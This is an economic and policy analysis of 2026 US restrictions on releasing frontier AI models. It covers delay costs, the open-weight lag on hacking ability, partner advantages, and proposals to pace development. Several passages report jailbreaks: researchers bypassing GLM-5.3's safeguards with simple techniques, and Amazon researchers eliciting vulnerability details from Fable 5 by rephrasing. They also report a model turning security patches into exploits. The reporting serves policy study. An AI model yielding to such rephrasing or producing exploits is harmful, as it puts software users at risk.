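Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year from a model that is 180 days ahead of its closest rival. If officials hold the model back for 30 days, the developer loses a sixth of its lead. It also loses about $1.6 billion in sales if those sales are lost rather than postponed.

If the rival still catches up on the same date, the developer loses sales because it has 150 days to sell the better product instead of 180. If customers wait and buy the same amount a month later, the developer loses mainly the interest on $1.6 billion, which is about $14 million at 10% a year. The true cost is probably between these two figures. If officials also hold the rival back for 30 days, the lead doesn't shrink.

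A shorter lead can also reduce safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information and e at 1, a team with a lead of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6. If the team loses a sixth of that lead, its safety level falls to 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 50%. But if the tier also reduces e to 0.75, the team's safety level rises to 0.67. A delay could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether it mostly shrinks the prize or the lead.

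The 30 days in the June executive order could cost the developer far less than $1.6 billion, because they come before the release to trusted partners and the developer can give officials access while it finishes its own tests. The public waits longer only if the government's review or the partner stage runs past the date when the developer would otherwise have released the model. The public got GPT-5.6 Sol 13 days after the approved customers did. A delay of that length would cost at most about $700 million for a model earning $20 billion a year.

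A hold on a single release matters more when models go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 about ten weeks after launching it, so a 30-day hold on that model alone would have cut its time as the company's newest public model by more than 40%. If officials held every release for 30 days, each model would reach the public a month later, but the gaps between releases would stay the same, so the developer would lose a month once rather than with every release.

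Fear of future holds could cost more than any of the losses above. In June, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the government's intervention "hugely bearish" for investors, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that Anthropic was then worth nearly $1 trillion. If investors cut such a company's valuation by 1%, its shareholders would lose about $10 billion, roughly six times the lost sales in the example.

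### How long a restricted model stays ahead

Once somebody releases an open-weight model as capable as a restricted one, attackers can download it and no longer need to get past the developer's vetting. The White House's framework reportedly covers only closed models, so it doesn't prevent this.

The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, just as news came out that officials might start approving partner lists. The Next Web reported that the model matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. In *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Shen (2026) cited analysts who thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks.

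*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a broader measure and got a less dramatic result. It took a combined index and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each open model's score. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when it was released on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it had reached 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

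The estimated lag is longer for hacking ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 4 months behind the frontier on separate hacking tasks and almost 7 months behind on long simulated attacks. The research group Epoch AI also tracks the hacking gap in *Open-weight models*, and its latest estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is 6 to 7 months. The benchmark study *How far behind are open models?* found a larger gap on tests with unpublished questions than on public ones, possibly because developers had trained on the public questions.

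| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with unpublished questions | 8–10 months |

These estimates all cover models that outsiders could test. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real lag longer.

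Mythos Preview is a direct test of how long a restriction can last. In July, AISI warned that its figures couldn't be used to predict whether open models would match the sudden jump in hacking ability that Mythos had shown in April. By mid-September, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI and Epoch AI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking.

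Glasswing's first partners therefore had a head start of a little over five months, during which they had to find flaws and repair them. Suppose it takes three months to write a repair, release it and get users to install it. With a five-month head start, a partner admitted at launch has two months to find flaws that users can fix in time, and a partner admitted two months later has none. If the head start is six and a half months, the first partner has three and a half months and the second has one and a half.

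The danger grows once attackers have an equivalent model. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes from six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release. Faster vetting and repairs may therefore help defenders more than a stricter partner list.

Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* went too far in June when it argued that the progress of open models had settled the question of restriction. Partners found thousands of vulnerabilities during their head start, and an open model that matches April's Mythos still trails November's. A developer can keep a tier useful by replacing the restricted model, as Anthropic has done. But each model stays exclusive only briefly, so an agency that takes a year to approve a partner will usually be giving it capabilities that outsiders can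 already get from an open model.

Restriction might also lengthen the lag, since competitors can't easily copy a model they can't use. The lag is longer for hacking than for general ability, but something other than restriction probably explains much of the difference, because AISI measured a hacking lag of 6–10 months through most of 2025, before Glasswing existed.

### Approved partners, excluded rivals and foreign buyers

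Even a short head start can be valuable to a partner if its customers rarely change supplier. Suppose two security companies each have 500 customers that pay $200,000 a year, and only one company gets a restricted model. If 10% of the other company's customers switch to it during the five months before an equivalent model becomes available, it gains $10 million in annual sales. If those customers stay for three years, the gain is $30 million, most of it earned after the equivalent model is available.

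No public study seems to have measured such gains. They should be largest for companies that sell security testing, because excluded rivals can't buy the offensive skills the work requires. The 20 or so customers that got GPT-5.6 Sol early had less than two weeks to benefit.

Some partners also compete with the developer. According to media reports that Roytburg described, the June shutdown of Fable 5 began after researchers at Amazon got the model to reveal information about software flaws by rephrasing a question. Amazon took the finding to the White House. Amazon's cloud division was a Glasswing launch partner, and the company is one of Anthropic's largest investors, but it also sells competing models. Amazon may well have been alarmed by the finding, and according to some reports it told Anthropic first. Still, when officials can stop a competitor's sales, reporting a flaw to them can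 also be a way to compete. Officials could reduce the incentive to report flaws for that purpose by having an independent tester confirm a reported flaw before acting on it.

There is no good evidence yet that restrictions have driven foreign buyers away. Axios reported in June that use of Chinese open models had surged on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers buy access to many models. Axios linked the surge to efforts to save money, and OpenRouter's ranking doesn't show which customers are foreign. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, published in October, that the model cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. It scored 55 on one independent index, compared with 58 for Opus. Many customers would consider that a good deal even without restrictions.

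The June shutdown is little help in separating these causes, because Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for Americans as well as foreigners, which left no unaffected group for comparison. Long contracts would be more informative. If foreign banks and governments start signing contracts that pay more for a worse model because the US government can't switch it off, the restrictions are probably part of the reason.

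### Who should set the pace?

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, objected to the restrictions because China wouldn't follow them. After Kimi K3 appeared, he wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." The strongest version of his case is that officials are slowing only the models they can control. A 30-day delay to the public release of a leading American model would remove about a third of the 93-day lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro.

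The actual delays, however, were shorter and mostly affected sales. The overall gap hasn't clearly narrowed either. Epoch AI put it at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and Raschka's figure for December is about three. The evidence on hacking supports Sacks somewhat better, since AISI found a narrower gap there in 2026 than in 2025. But hacking is also the area where releasing a model without safeguards would do the most damage.

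Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI development to slow down more than the tier slows it. In September 2026, he called for the industry to pace its development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

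Unlike a restricted tier, that wait would slow research directly. It would also apply to everyone covered by the law, which matters a lot in Gan's model. If one of three developers cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three together, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of compute to 35%. The resulting reduction in risk is only 27% of what a rule binding all three would achieve. The White House Accord, which calls for audits but sets no limit on speed, doesn't slow the race in the model.

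Gan's model leaves out foreign competitors, which are the main difficulty with Amodei's plan. One 90-day wait is nearly as long as the lead that American developers' public models have over Kimi K3.1 Pro. Their private models are probably further ahead, and Chinese developers might slow down too if they rely on copying American progress, but neither is certain. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg*, Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". Strict rules do tend to favour established developers, which is a reason to apply them only to the most capable models, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

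Developers and their investors have a narrower complaint, that case-by-case approvals are unpredictable. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target." If a review always takes 30 days, a developer can start it 30 days before launch and lose no time. If it takes anywhere from 0 to 60 days, with every length equally likely, a developer that starts 30 days ahead will launch 7.5 days late on average. For the $20 billion model, that uncertainty costs about $400 million, even though the average review still takes 30 days.

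Under fixed rules, however, developers could game the benchmarks, as Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, warned. Officials could keep the test questions secret but publish the deadline, the criteria and the reasons for any refusal. That would give developers most of the certainty they want without telling them how to pass.

A much larger change would be to replace the competing companies with one project. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, set out the case for a partnership in which the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies would train frontier models together at shared, heavily guarded sites. Belfield compared this with private projects and a purely national one.

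| Test | Private companies | One national project | One allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Secure | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Safe | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Avoids a hostile race | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Peaceful | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Hard to misuse | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Feasible | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

Belfield argues that companies hurry under market pressure, while a single country with its own project would alarm others and could misuse its power. Several democratic governments could check each other and would have less reason to rush. These rankings are Belfield's judgements, and the last row could outweigh all the others. Belfield's closest comparison is the F-35 fighter, which allies paid for together and became notorious for delays and overspending.

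Armstrong and colleagues also recommended merging teams, but a merger among allies would still leave China as a rival. With µ at 2 and full information, five companies with an enmity of 0.5 face a 45% chance of disaster. If they become two hostile blocs with an enmity of 1, the chance falls only to 42%. Nearly all the benefit of having fewer teams disappears because the remaining two are more afraid of losing. An allied project would therefore need some understanding with China to make the race much safer.
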